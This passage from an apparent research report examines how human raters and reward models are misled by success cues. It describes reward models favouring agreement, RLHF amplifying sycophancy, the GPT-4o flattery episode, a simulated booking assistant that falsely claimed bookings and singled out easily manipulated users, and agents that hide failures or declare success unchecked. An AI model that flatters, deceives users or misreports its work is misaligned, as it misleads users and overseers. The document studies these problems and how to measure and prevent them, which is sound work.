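When approval rises but correctness stays the same, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters may just have stopped rejecting correct work, which would be harmless. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell whether this happened or raters started approving more incorrect work. Wen and colleagues could tell because they separately measured the false approval rate, which is how often raters approve incorrect work.

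The theorem doesn't predict how large the errors will be. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the best-scoring behaviour, and raters who don't know how the agent tends to behave. If raters knew the agent's tendencies exactly and reasoned perfectly, their average estimate would be correct even without a log. Real users are somewhere in between, since someone who has found several hidden failures will probably trust the next empty log less. Lang and colleagues tested the theory only on tiny simulated tasks with simulated raters, where the agents mostly changed their behaviour at the predicted levels of suspicion.

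### Biases in recent reward models

A reward model can learn a rater's occasional mistake as a rule and apply it to millions of answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models, including the top model in a widely used ranking at the time. Each test changed one feature of an answer and kept its content the same.

All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the direct one above the hesitant one, although an honest warning would be more useful.

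The reward models also favored agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own and had a user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models still preferred the wrong answer 58% of the time.

Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. The oldest reward model favoured them. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. The methods used to clean the data can therefore add biases that didn't come from the raters.

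All five reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled a particular AI model's writing. For most writing styles, the resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in the rankings, but for some it accounted for between 4% and 16%. A company that uses such a reward model to compare AI systems could favour a familiar style.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether a bias towards agreement grows under optimisation. For factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

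The researchers then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer endorsed the false belief more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had, which for most prompts was to correct the user.

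Shapira and colleagues also derive how fast the behaviour changes. If p is the probability that the model endorses the false belief before training, then under weak training pressure β

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a model that endorses the belief half the time and about 0.02 for one that endorses it 2% of the time. For the same difference in reward, the second model's behaviour changes about 13 times more slowly. This is a reason to expect less damage in models that already give the correct answer consistently, at least while the pressure is weak.

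A majority of raters who prefer agreement doesn't guarantee a biased reward model either, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives extra weight to one-sided results. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45%, and in the tenth they prefer the correction by 99% to 1%. The formula works with log-odds (the logarithm of one share divided by the other), which average

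0.9 × ln(55/45) + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ 0.18 − 0.46 = −0.28.

Because the result is negative, the reward model will on average favour correction. A few comparisons in which raters clearly recognise the error can therefore outweigh many in which they lean slightly the wrong way, provided the formula describes the raters well.

Both studies used public reward models and mostly used questions with a definite answer. The leading companies keep their reward models private, and those may be better or worse. Neither study traced a particular bias back to the people who gave the ratings.

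### Training on users' reactions

Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings reward agreement most when users rate answers to their own prompts, as they do with thumbs up and thumbs down, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that supports it. They did not test this idea, but it fits the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April.

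According to OpenAI, the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the influence of the primary one. In the selection model, this corresponds to raising b. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

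According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of the expert testers had found the model slightly off. The testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

The case shows that training on users' ratings can make a widely used product worse in ways that a trial with users doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that users misjudged the answers, because they may have just enjoyed the flattery. Ratings collected later, after users had acted on the advice, might have helped to show which it was. OpenAI also changed several things at once and hasn't published figures that would separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the rest.

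In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking assistant learned to tell users that it had made a booking when it had failed to. This is close to a disguised loss, except that the user sees no payout to compare with the stake. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, models learned to recognise them and treat them differently while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this. Real users might react less predictably, though, and some would find out about the missing booking and complain.

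Carroll also worked on Chandna and colleagues' critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people and that this has happened in real products, but they doubt that the experiment reveals much about how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

Public votes can create a similar incentive. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, as ranking second on Arena, then called LMArena. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version, which it described as optimised for conversation and which differed from the one developers could download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and changed its rules. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd on the site.

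Voters may have overrated the experimental version's accuracy, or they may have found it more pleasant to talk to. The two versions could also have differed in ability. A drop of 30 places is a strong sign that tuning a model for voters can change its rank, but we can't tell how often the voters were wrong without comparing the two versions' correctness.

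## How to test whether raters are being misled

The case of Llama 4 Maverick shows that popularity alone can't reveal how often raters are wrong. Testing whether a success cue misleads them requires establishing which outputs are wrong, then changing only the cue. The five steps below do this without access to the model's training, so an outside researcher could carry them out as well as a developer.

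### Step 1: Build a set of outputs with known verdicts

The set needs plenty of wrong outputs, because those are the only ones raters can falsely approve. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate. Their measure therefore gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones. A random sample from such a model would need about 2,000 outputs to include 200 wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by including many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

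Testers can collect a model's own mistakes or plant mistakes in correct outputs. The model's own mistakes are more realistic, but testers can use only those that somebody has found, which may be the ones that are easier to find. With planted mistakes, testers know what is wrong and where, but models may rarely make mistakes of that kind.

The ground truth can contain the same mistakes that raters make. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI systems that check whether academic references are real. Its data include 52 genuine papers that were labelled as fabricated until an audit corrected them. When three AI raters judged these papers and 80 fabricated ones, their majority vote was right about 97.5% of the fabricated papers but only 32.7% of the genuine ones, so it would have confirmed most of the original mistakes.

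The AI system under test can also influence the ground truth. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI system's scores for teaching videos. A researcher then decided the ground-truth scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. The AI was off by an average of 0.55 points on a five-point scale when compared with those scores, but by 0.85 when compared with the consensus the experts had reached before seeing its scores.

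Testers are safer using a different kind of check from the one raters use, such as running a program against thorough tests, looking up a reference in a database or giving specialists unlimited time. They should also recheck a sample of the outputs they labelled correct, because any errors they missed will be among those outputs.

A set in which half of the outputs are wrong may also make raters more watchful than usual, because people miss rare targets far more often than common ones. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this applies even to trained radiologists and airport screeners. The opposite can also happen. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites research in which people became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer, and notes that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn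 after each judgement if they were right.

The rate at which raters approve wrong outputs in a test may differ from the rate in everyday work. A comparison of two versions is still fair if both contain the same share of wrong outputs and raters get the same feedback. To estimate the everyday rate, testers can add known errors to raters' normal workload, unannounced, about as often as errors naturally occur.

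### Step 2: Make two versions that differ in one cue

Some cues are easy to add or remove without changing anything else. A tester can remove bold text or add the sentence "All tests pass" to the end of an agent's report. If the program is wrong, that sentence may be false, which is acceptable when the agent's report is the cue being tested.

Testing whether tone or length sways raters requires rewriting the answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature, such as jargon, while staying roughly the same length. It then collected people's preferences on 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

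A rewrite can easily change the content, as probably happened when a model lengthened the legal documents in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. It might remove an error, add one or make an existing error easier to see. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should recheck both versions for correctness, and the tester should drop any pair whose verdicts differ. Having the model rewrite both versions also helps, because raters then aren't comparing a rewritten text with an original.

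Strict matching can leave an unrepresentative set of problems. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning and kept only problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats. This left 27 of 140 problems, which were probably easier than average.

### Step 3: Show each rater only one version of each output

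A rater who sees both versions of an output may guess the purpose of the test, or may find the error in the first version and remember it when judging the second. Wen and colleagues therefore showed each evaluator any given question only once, and didn't say which model had produced the output.

The simplest test gives one group of raters all the plain versions and another group all the versions with the cue, but one group may be more lenient by chance. Showing every rater half of the outputs plain and the other half with the cue, then swapping the halves for a second group of raters, is usually better. A lenient rater then affects both versions about equally. Steyvers and colleagues did this with nine versions of each answer, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Testers should also randomise the order, because order effects have complicated slot-machine experiments with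 negative sounds.

Raters who recognise test items may take more care over them than over ordinary work. Many projects include obvious checks to catch people who aren't reading. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day public comparison of AI models, included pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks. But noticing an off-topic answer is much easier than noticing a wrong date in a good one, so a tester learns more when a rater fails such a check than when a rater passes it. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowd workers who judged long texts passed a check the researchers designed to be simple and visible.

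Dong and colleagues hid their test items better. They altered at most three of the ten AI scores for each video, and the altered scores looked like all the others. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

### Step 4: Compare approval, correctness and false approval

Here is an illustrative result for 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs per version, with one rating of each:

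| | Plain | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50% | 50% |
| Correct outputs that raters approve | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 30% | 42% |
| All outputs that raters approve | 55% | 65% |

Anyone who looks only at the last row will think that the cue improved the outputs by 10 points. In fact, correctness is the same, and false approval has risen by 12 points. The standard error of that difference is

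√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 3 to 21 points. The cue probably raises false approval, but the effect could be trivial or very large. With only 50 wrong outputs per version, the interval would run from about −7 to 31, leaving it unclear whether the cue raises or lowers false approval.

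This calculation assumes that the 200 ratings of each version are independent. If ten people give 20 ratings each, they are not, because someone who approves one wrong output is more likely to approve the next. One very lenient person can change 20 ratings at once. If each person gives k ratings of wrong outputs, and any two of their ratings have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

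√(1 + (k − 1) × r).

With k = 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.4, which raises the standard error to 6.6 points. The interval then runs from about −1 to 25, so the test no longer rules out that the cue has no effect. Having 100 people rate a few outputs each is therefore better than having ten people rate many.

This formula applies when each rater sees only one version. If every rater sees some outputs plain and others with the cue, each rater's general leniency cancels out, but the cue may still sway some raters more than others. Ratings of the same output are also correlated, because some errors are easier to find. Dong and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by recalculating their results 5,000 times, each time randomly sampling whole videos instead of single ratings.

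### Lenient or less discerning?

In the example, raters with the cue approve more wrong outputs, but also more correct ones. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, these approval rates depend on two separate things: how well raters can tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and how convincing an output has to be before they approve it.

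The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of correctness. Correct outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater approves everything above a certain threshold. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of correct outputs approved) − z(share of wrong outputs approved).

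The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater is guessing. The threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ × [z(share of correct outputs approved) + z(share of wrong outputs approved)],

and a negative value means that the rater leans towards approval. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same approach to study when people accept an AI system's recommendations. In the example,

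plain: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37, c ≈ −0.16

with cue: d′ = 1.17 − (−0.20) ≈ 1.38, c ≈ −0.49.

The raters can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones about as well as before, but they have become more lenient. If the cue had instead raised approval of incorrect outputs to 42% and left approval of correct outputs at 80%, d′ would have fallen to 1.04, meaning that the cue had made errors harder to recognise.

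The two problems need different remedies. If raters have only become lenient, telling them how often outputs are wrong, or how much harm a wrong approval does, may be enough. Once they are strict enough to approve only 30% of wrong outputs again, they will approve 80% of correct ones. If their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (d′) has fallen to 1.04, they will approve only 70% of correct outputs at that same false approval rate. Those raters need better evidence, more time or training. For example, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a course on recognising AI-generated images raised analysts' d′ by 0.36 without significantly changing their criterion.

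Leniency is sometimes justified. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, the raters in the example approve about seven more correct outputs with the cue and only one more wrong one. Their leniency is worthwhile unless a wrong approval does more than six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. But it is still a problem if developers train a model on the ratings.

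Diagnosing the problem takes more data than detecting it. With 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs per version, the 95% interval for the change in d′ is roughly −0.4 to +0.4, even if all ratings are independent, so the result in the example is compatible with a real fall from 1.37 to 1.04. The formula fails when a rater approves all or none of the outputs in a group, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of outputs, so 10 approvals out of 10 count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

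### Step 5: Repeat the test after each round of training

The test needs new wrong outputs from the model after each round of training, because training changes the outputs and the errors that remain may be the ones raters are worst at finding, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI raters and an older, small model. When these raters saw the model's explanations, they caught 72% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had missed when they saw only the answer. After the model was trained further on preferences, they caught 60%.

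Raters also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On average, voters rejected both answers as bad 17.1% of the time. For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same network address, so keeping the same raters would probably not prevent the drift.

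Testers can correct for changes in raters' strictness by including a fixed set of the old model's outputs in every round. Suppose false approval was 30% for the old model and is 33% for the new one. If raters' false approval of the fixed outputs fell from 30% to 24% over the same period, they have become stricter. They now approve the new model's errors 9 points more often than the old model's (33% against 24%), not 3. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

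Raters may start to recognise the fixed outputs, so testers should show the outputs to new raters or hold some back. Direct comparisons need less correction. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

### Asking about the whole session

Researchers can test people's general impression of a long session with an AI system by adapting the win estimate from slot-machine studies. Raters work through a batch of outputs and then answer a question such as "How many of these 40 outputs worked without any repair?" The question should define success, as in Graydon's experiments.

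Suppose 20 of the 40 outputs work. One group sees the batch with the cue and estimates on average that 28 work, while another sees it without the cue and estimates 24. Both groups are too optimistic, but only half of the first group's error comes from the cue. Without the second group, the tester would have blamed the cue for all of it.

The estimate doesn't show whether raters misjudged individual outputs or misremembered the session. A third group can test this by rating each output as it appears, with the cue. If this group approves 25 of the 40, the remaining three in the first group's estimate probably come from memory or general impression. This has to be a separate group because people who have just pressed thumbs up 25 times may recall the number rather than estimate it.

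Raters may answer a vague question about a session differently from a precise one. After the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the most common overall favourite among participants was a format in which the model states a plan and then carries it out. They had located only 57% of the planted errors in that format, against 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. But when asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they most often chose plain step-by-step reasoning (16 of 50). Each participant judged each format only once in the error task, so the two percentages are imprecise.

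### What published audits have found

The largest recent audit is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It asked 475 crowd workers, who could search the web, to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, then compared their verdicts with those of high-quality human raters. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on about five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6%.

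This gain is smaller than it would be if the workers had made mistakes independently. If five workers each had a 75% chance of being right about every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Many of the workers must therefore have been wrong about the same sentences, although the verdict treated as correct may itself have been wrong for some of these. In a later round with the same pool of workers, individual accuracy was 82.7%. Practice probably helped, but less accurate workers may also have dropped out.

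Experts can miss errors too. In Dong and colleagues' study, 12 experts rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some scores by at least two points, and had excluded errors that viewers couldn't verify from the video. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score in about 77% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04, which means that raters with a neutral criterion would catch about 70% of the errors and wrongly flag about 30% of the correct scores.

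Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With 152 judgements in each condition, the standard error of this difference is at least 4 points, so the explanations may have slightly lowered the students' accuracy, slightly raised it or had no effect.

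| Audit | Raters | What they judged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 475 crowd workers | Factual sentences | 24.9% of individual verdicts, 19.4% of majority verdicts |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | AI scores for videos | Wrong in about 23% of comparisons between a planted error and a correct score |
| Zhu and colleagues | 19 students | Maths answers | 16.4% without an explanation, 19.1% with one |
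| Lim and colleagues | 50 people recruited in university classes | Reasoning in six formats | Failed to locate 5% to 48% of planted errors, flagged 8% to 21% of correct reasoning |

The table can't show whether experts are better raters than crowd workers, because the studies measured errors in different ways and the tasks differed in difficulty.

The most quoted figure on public votes is weaker evidence. Surge AI, which sells human ratings, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable, and its disagreement with a vote doesn't prove that the voter was wrong.

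## Changing what raters see

If a test shows that a cue misleads raters, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, tested this remedy and a stronger one with 157 people, who each played 300 spins on a slot machine simulator. One group heard the usual jingle after both wins and disguised losses. A second group heard nothing after disguised losses. The third heard an unpleasant "raspberry" after every loss, disguised or plain.

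The players then looked at 20 outcomes, said whether each was a win or a loss, and estimated how many of their 300 spins had paid more than they wagered. With the usual sounds, most players classified disguised losses as wins and overestimated how often they had won. According to a later summary by Scarfe and colleagues, muting the disguised losses lowered the estimates only slightly and did not significantly increase the number of players who recognised them as losses. With the raspberry, most players recognised the disguised losses, and their estimates were close to the true number.

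Muting may have failed because players still saw the celebratory animations. The raspberry gave them a single cue that correctly separated wins from losses. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, adding a clear sign that something failed will help more than deleting a confident closing message.

### Negative sounds and the order of play

In their own two experiments, Scarfe and colleagues had each player try both the standard sounds and the negative ones. In the first, 73 students played 200 spins on each version, with 27 wins, 39 disguised losses and 134 plain losses. The raspberry followed every loss, which meant 86.5% of spins. In the second, with 70 students, it followed only the disguised losses. The average win estimates were:

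| | Standard sounds | Negative sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, standard version first | 50.0 | 38.2 |
| Experiment 1, negative version first | 44.2 | 45.7 |
| Experiment 2, standard version first | 49.4 | 38.5 |
| Experiment 2, negative version first | 52.9 | 49.9 |

The raspberry clearly lowered estimates only among players who had started with the standard version, and even their estimate of 38 wins was about 40% too high. The share of disguised losses that these players counted as wins, m, fell from 0.59 to 0.29. Players who started with the negative version estimated 46 wins for it, not significantly lower than the other group's estimate of 50 for the standard version.

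Scarfe and colleagues suggest that people who start with the standard version learn how often a machine gives celebratory feedback, so they notice when the raspberry is introduced and look more closely. People who start with the raspberry have nothing to compare it with. If so, experienced gamblers should benefit in either order, because they already know what a normal machine sounds like, but the researchers did not test any.

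The procedure may also explain part of the result. Players gave both estimates at the end, so those who started with the negative version had just played the standard one when they gave their estimates, and may have mixed up the two. The 2015 experiment avoided this problem because each person played only one version. The order effect is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

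Players' pauses changed more consistently than their estimates. In both experiments, even in the first game, the raspberry made pauses after disguised losses less like pauses after small wins. The raspberry lasted as long as the jingle, so the change wasn't just players waiting for a longer sound to end. The raspberry may have changed how players reacted to single spins without changing their impression of the whole session. That is somewhat encouraging for AI ratings, because most of them concern one output at a time.

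The negative version made players' judgments more accurate, but players who switched to it from the standard version enjoyed the game less. Their average enjoyment fell from 2.5 to 1.9 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 2.2 in the second. Enjoyment did not fall among players who started with the negative version. If a company makes failures more visible, users may likewise like its product less, even if their ratings become more accurate. The company should therefore compare two models only under the same display.

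### Britain's ban on celebrating losses

Since 31 October 2021, online slot games in Britain "must not celebrate" any return no larger than the total stake. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* gives the reasons for the rule and guidance on it. Games could still show the amount paid, briefly display the winning lines and play a short sound, provided it differed from the sound for a real win. The rule covered existing games as well as new ones, because most games on the market would otherwise have kept their celebrations.

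Of the operators that responded to the proposal, 22 opposed it and 17 supported it. One complained that "the line between information and celebration is vague". The Commission chose not to list permitted sounds and graphics and left operators to judge whether their games complied.

The Gambling Commission's *Proposal 4* explains that the ban applied to all online casino games from 17 January 2025. It doesn't cover live croupiers, although some operators admitted that a croupier may not know whether a customer has won more than they staked, and so may congratulate someone who has lost money. An AI agent's closing message can have the same fault if the agent announces success without checking the result.

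Slot games also had to start displaying the time elapsed and the player's net position, which the Gambling Commission defines as total winnings minus total losses since the session began. Some operators warned that a permanent display would become "just another piece of information that blends into the general game". According to the law firm Wiggin, the net-position rule now covers all casino games except poker between players.

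In June 2023 the regulator, the Gambling Commission, published its *Assessment of online games design changes*. In the six months after the changes, 6.9% of sessions lasted more than an hour, compared with 7.8% in the six months before. But the Commission had introduced several measures at once, including a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin and a ban on automatic play. The pandemic was also affecting gambling habits, and some companies had made voluntary changes at other times. The Commission says these complications make it very difficult to attribute an effect to any one measure.

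The figures most relevant to perception hardly changed. The share of surveyed slot players who said they were aware of how much they spent per game went from 86% in September 2021 to 84% in March 2022. The share who said they were aware of how much time they spent went from 76% to 77%. These figures show whether players felt informed, not whether they knew the right amount. The evaluation's main outcomes don't include players' estimates of how often they had won, so it can't show whether the ban on celebrations corrected those estimates.

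The laboratory experiments don't settle this either. The British rule goes further than muting because it removes celebratory animations as well as sounds. But it doesn't require a signal that players have lost, such as the raspberry.

### Reporting failure as prominently as success

An equivalent rule for AI agents would bar an interface from showing a green tick or the word "Done" if a required step had failed or never run. The software that runs an agent already records which commands returned errors and which tests failed, so it could display these failures as prominently as the successes. The software should report them itself rather than rely on the agent, because training on ratings can teach an agent to leave failures out. Errors that no check has found will stay hidden, but the interface can list what nobody has checked.

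No published experiment appears to compare ratings of the same agent report with and without a prominent list of failures. The nearest evidence concerns labels that show how confident a chatbot is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label or percentage, information about sources, or neither. These indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

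The labels are still worth considering despite the disappearance, since most people rate an answer before they learn whether it is right. A bigger problem is that people disagree about what "confidence" means. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues heard it described as the probability that the answer is correct, the share of the answer that is correct, and how closely the answer follows its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. A message such as "2 of 14 tests failed" is harder to misread because it reports test results rather than the system's assessment of its own work.

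Warnings can also make people too strict. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. This looks more like people becoming stricter than getting better at telling right from wrong. A failure notice could have the same effect if it displayed a harmless warning about code style as prominently as a report of lost data.

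### Test results beside the system's own summary

People are poor at judging whether code will run by looking at it. *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that call web services, asked annotators whether generated code could run successfully. Their answers matched an automatic check only 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.05. The annotators overestimated how much of the code would run, yet they agreed closely with each other, so extra annotators would probably have repeated the mistake.

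When the annotators instead judged three specific parts of each call to a web service, such as whether the address was right, kappa rose to 0.90. They could therefore read the relevant details but did not combine them into a correct overall verdict. This is a good reason to show raters the result of running the code. However, the comparison changed the question raters answered, not what they saw, so it doesn't show how much they would gain from seeing test results.

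Some rating sites already show what happens when the code runs. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets people compare two models' programs by their source code and their behaviour, such as a working web page or game. It instructs AI judges to compare the results first and to inspect the code if the results don't show which program is better.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed 4,731 conversations from the site and found that for 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%), neither model won more than about 60% of the votes. Detecting a preference that weak would take more than 300 votes per pair. The votes may have been close because some of the models were about equally good, or because people also care about readability and design, which running a program doesn't fully reveal. The close votes therefore don't show whether seeing the results helps people tell good code from bad. A better test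 would be to show two groups the same programs but give only one group the results. No such comparison seems to have been published.

Test results can also mislead raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote. An interface that shows "all 12 tests passed" should therefore also show who wrote the tests and what they cover. If the agent wrote them, the result is not independent evidence that the agent's summary is correct.

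### Net time and plain text

For someone using an AI system, the equivalent of a gambler's net position is the time saved or lost. Software can record how long the user spends writing prompts, waiting, checking and making repairs. It can't measure how long the same job would have taken without AI, so the user has to estimate this before starting. In the earlier example of importing customer records, the display would eventually show "75 minutes so far, 60 estimated without AI".

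Nobody seems to have tested whether such a display makes ratings of AI more accurate. It might be useful because the METR programmers misjudged their own speed. But the slot-machine evidence suggests that a small counter might not help much. Players in the sound experiments misjudged their wins even though the screen showed the stake and payout, and players in Britain didn't report greater awareness after their net position was displayed. A single message when the user marks the job as finished might work better than a permanent clock, but that is also untested.

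A plain-text view would hide bold text, colours and emoji so that raters focus on the content. Unlike a statistical correction for style, it changes what raters see before they decide. Here too, there seems to be no published experiment with human raters. The benefit is likely to be small, by analogy with muted slot machines, because a plain answer can still be long, confident and flattering.

Removing all formatting could make ratings less accurate. Some respondents told the British regulator that sounds and large text help to present information clearly. Tables of figures and properly indented code also do this. A sensible plain view would keep these and remove only decoration. Developers could assign it at random to half of the ratings. If the ranking of models then differed between the two halves, they would know that decoration was influencing raters, but not whether it was misleading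 them.

### Marking quotations as verified

Many AI systems support their answers with links to sources, but few readers follow them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a browsing study, found that only 1% of visits to a page with a Google AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. Both rates were highest with ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4.

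Extra attention may not be enough either. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who saw references spent longer on their first task and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that invalid links in that task lowered trust.

Some raters do care whether references are sound. *SciArena* (2025) collects votes on answers about scientific literature, and its voters preferred references that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *Search Arena*, by contrast, irrelevant references helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers marked down responses whose in-text references didn't match the list at the end. These judges may have been more careful than ordinary users, but they could also see such a mismatch without opening any source.

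It therefore makes sense to put the evidence on the page. An interface could show the exact sentence from the source beside each claim and mark it "verified" if a program finds the same words in the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well AI models can supply such quotations. They gave 14 models relevant extracts from four medical guidelines, asked 222 questions and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A program checked that the quotations were genuine, and an AI judge decided whether they supported the whole claim:

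| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

A "verified" mark next to each genuine quotation in Claude Opus 5's output would be literally true, but a reader who took it to mean that the quotation supported the whole claim would be wrong about 62% of the marked claims. The mark would add a new success cue that readers would probably find persuasive.

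Most of these claims were not false, and the quotations usually supported part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The model had often quoted too little. An interface should therefore use one mark to show that the quoted words are in the source and another to show that they support the whole claim. A program can reliably check only whether the words are in the source, so a person or an AI judge has to assess the support, and either may be wrong.

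Zhang and colleagues measured the quotations but not their effect on readers. Google DeepMind's study of crowd workers measured how quotations and several other kinds of AI help affected raters.

### Evidence, verdicts and critiques from AI assistants

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each sentence. They showed different parts of its output to different groups of crowd workers. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain. Its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time, which was less often than unaided workers were.

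Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than unaided workers. When the AI's verdict (which they didn't see) was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers, with 64.0% accuracy against 61.5%.

Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised workers' accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. But on the sentences it had misjudged, workers did significantly worse than without help, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This happened even though the interface warned them in several places that the AI could be wrong. Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent the problem either.

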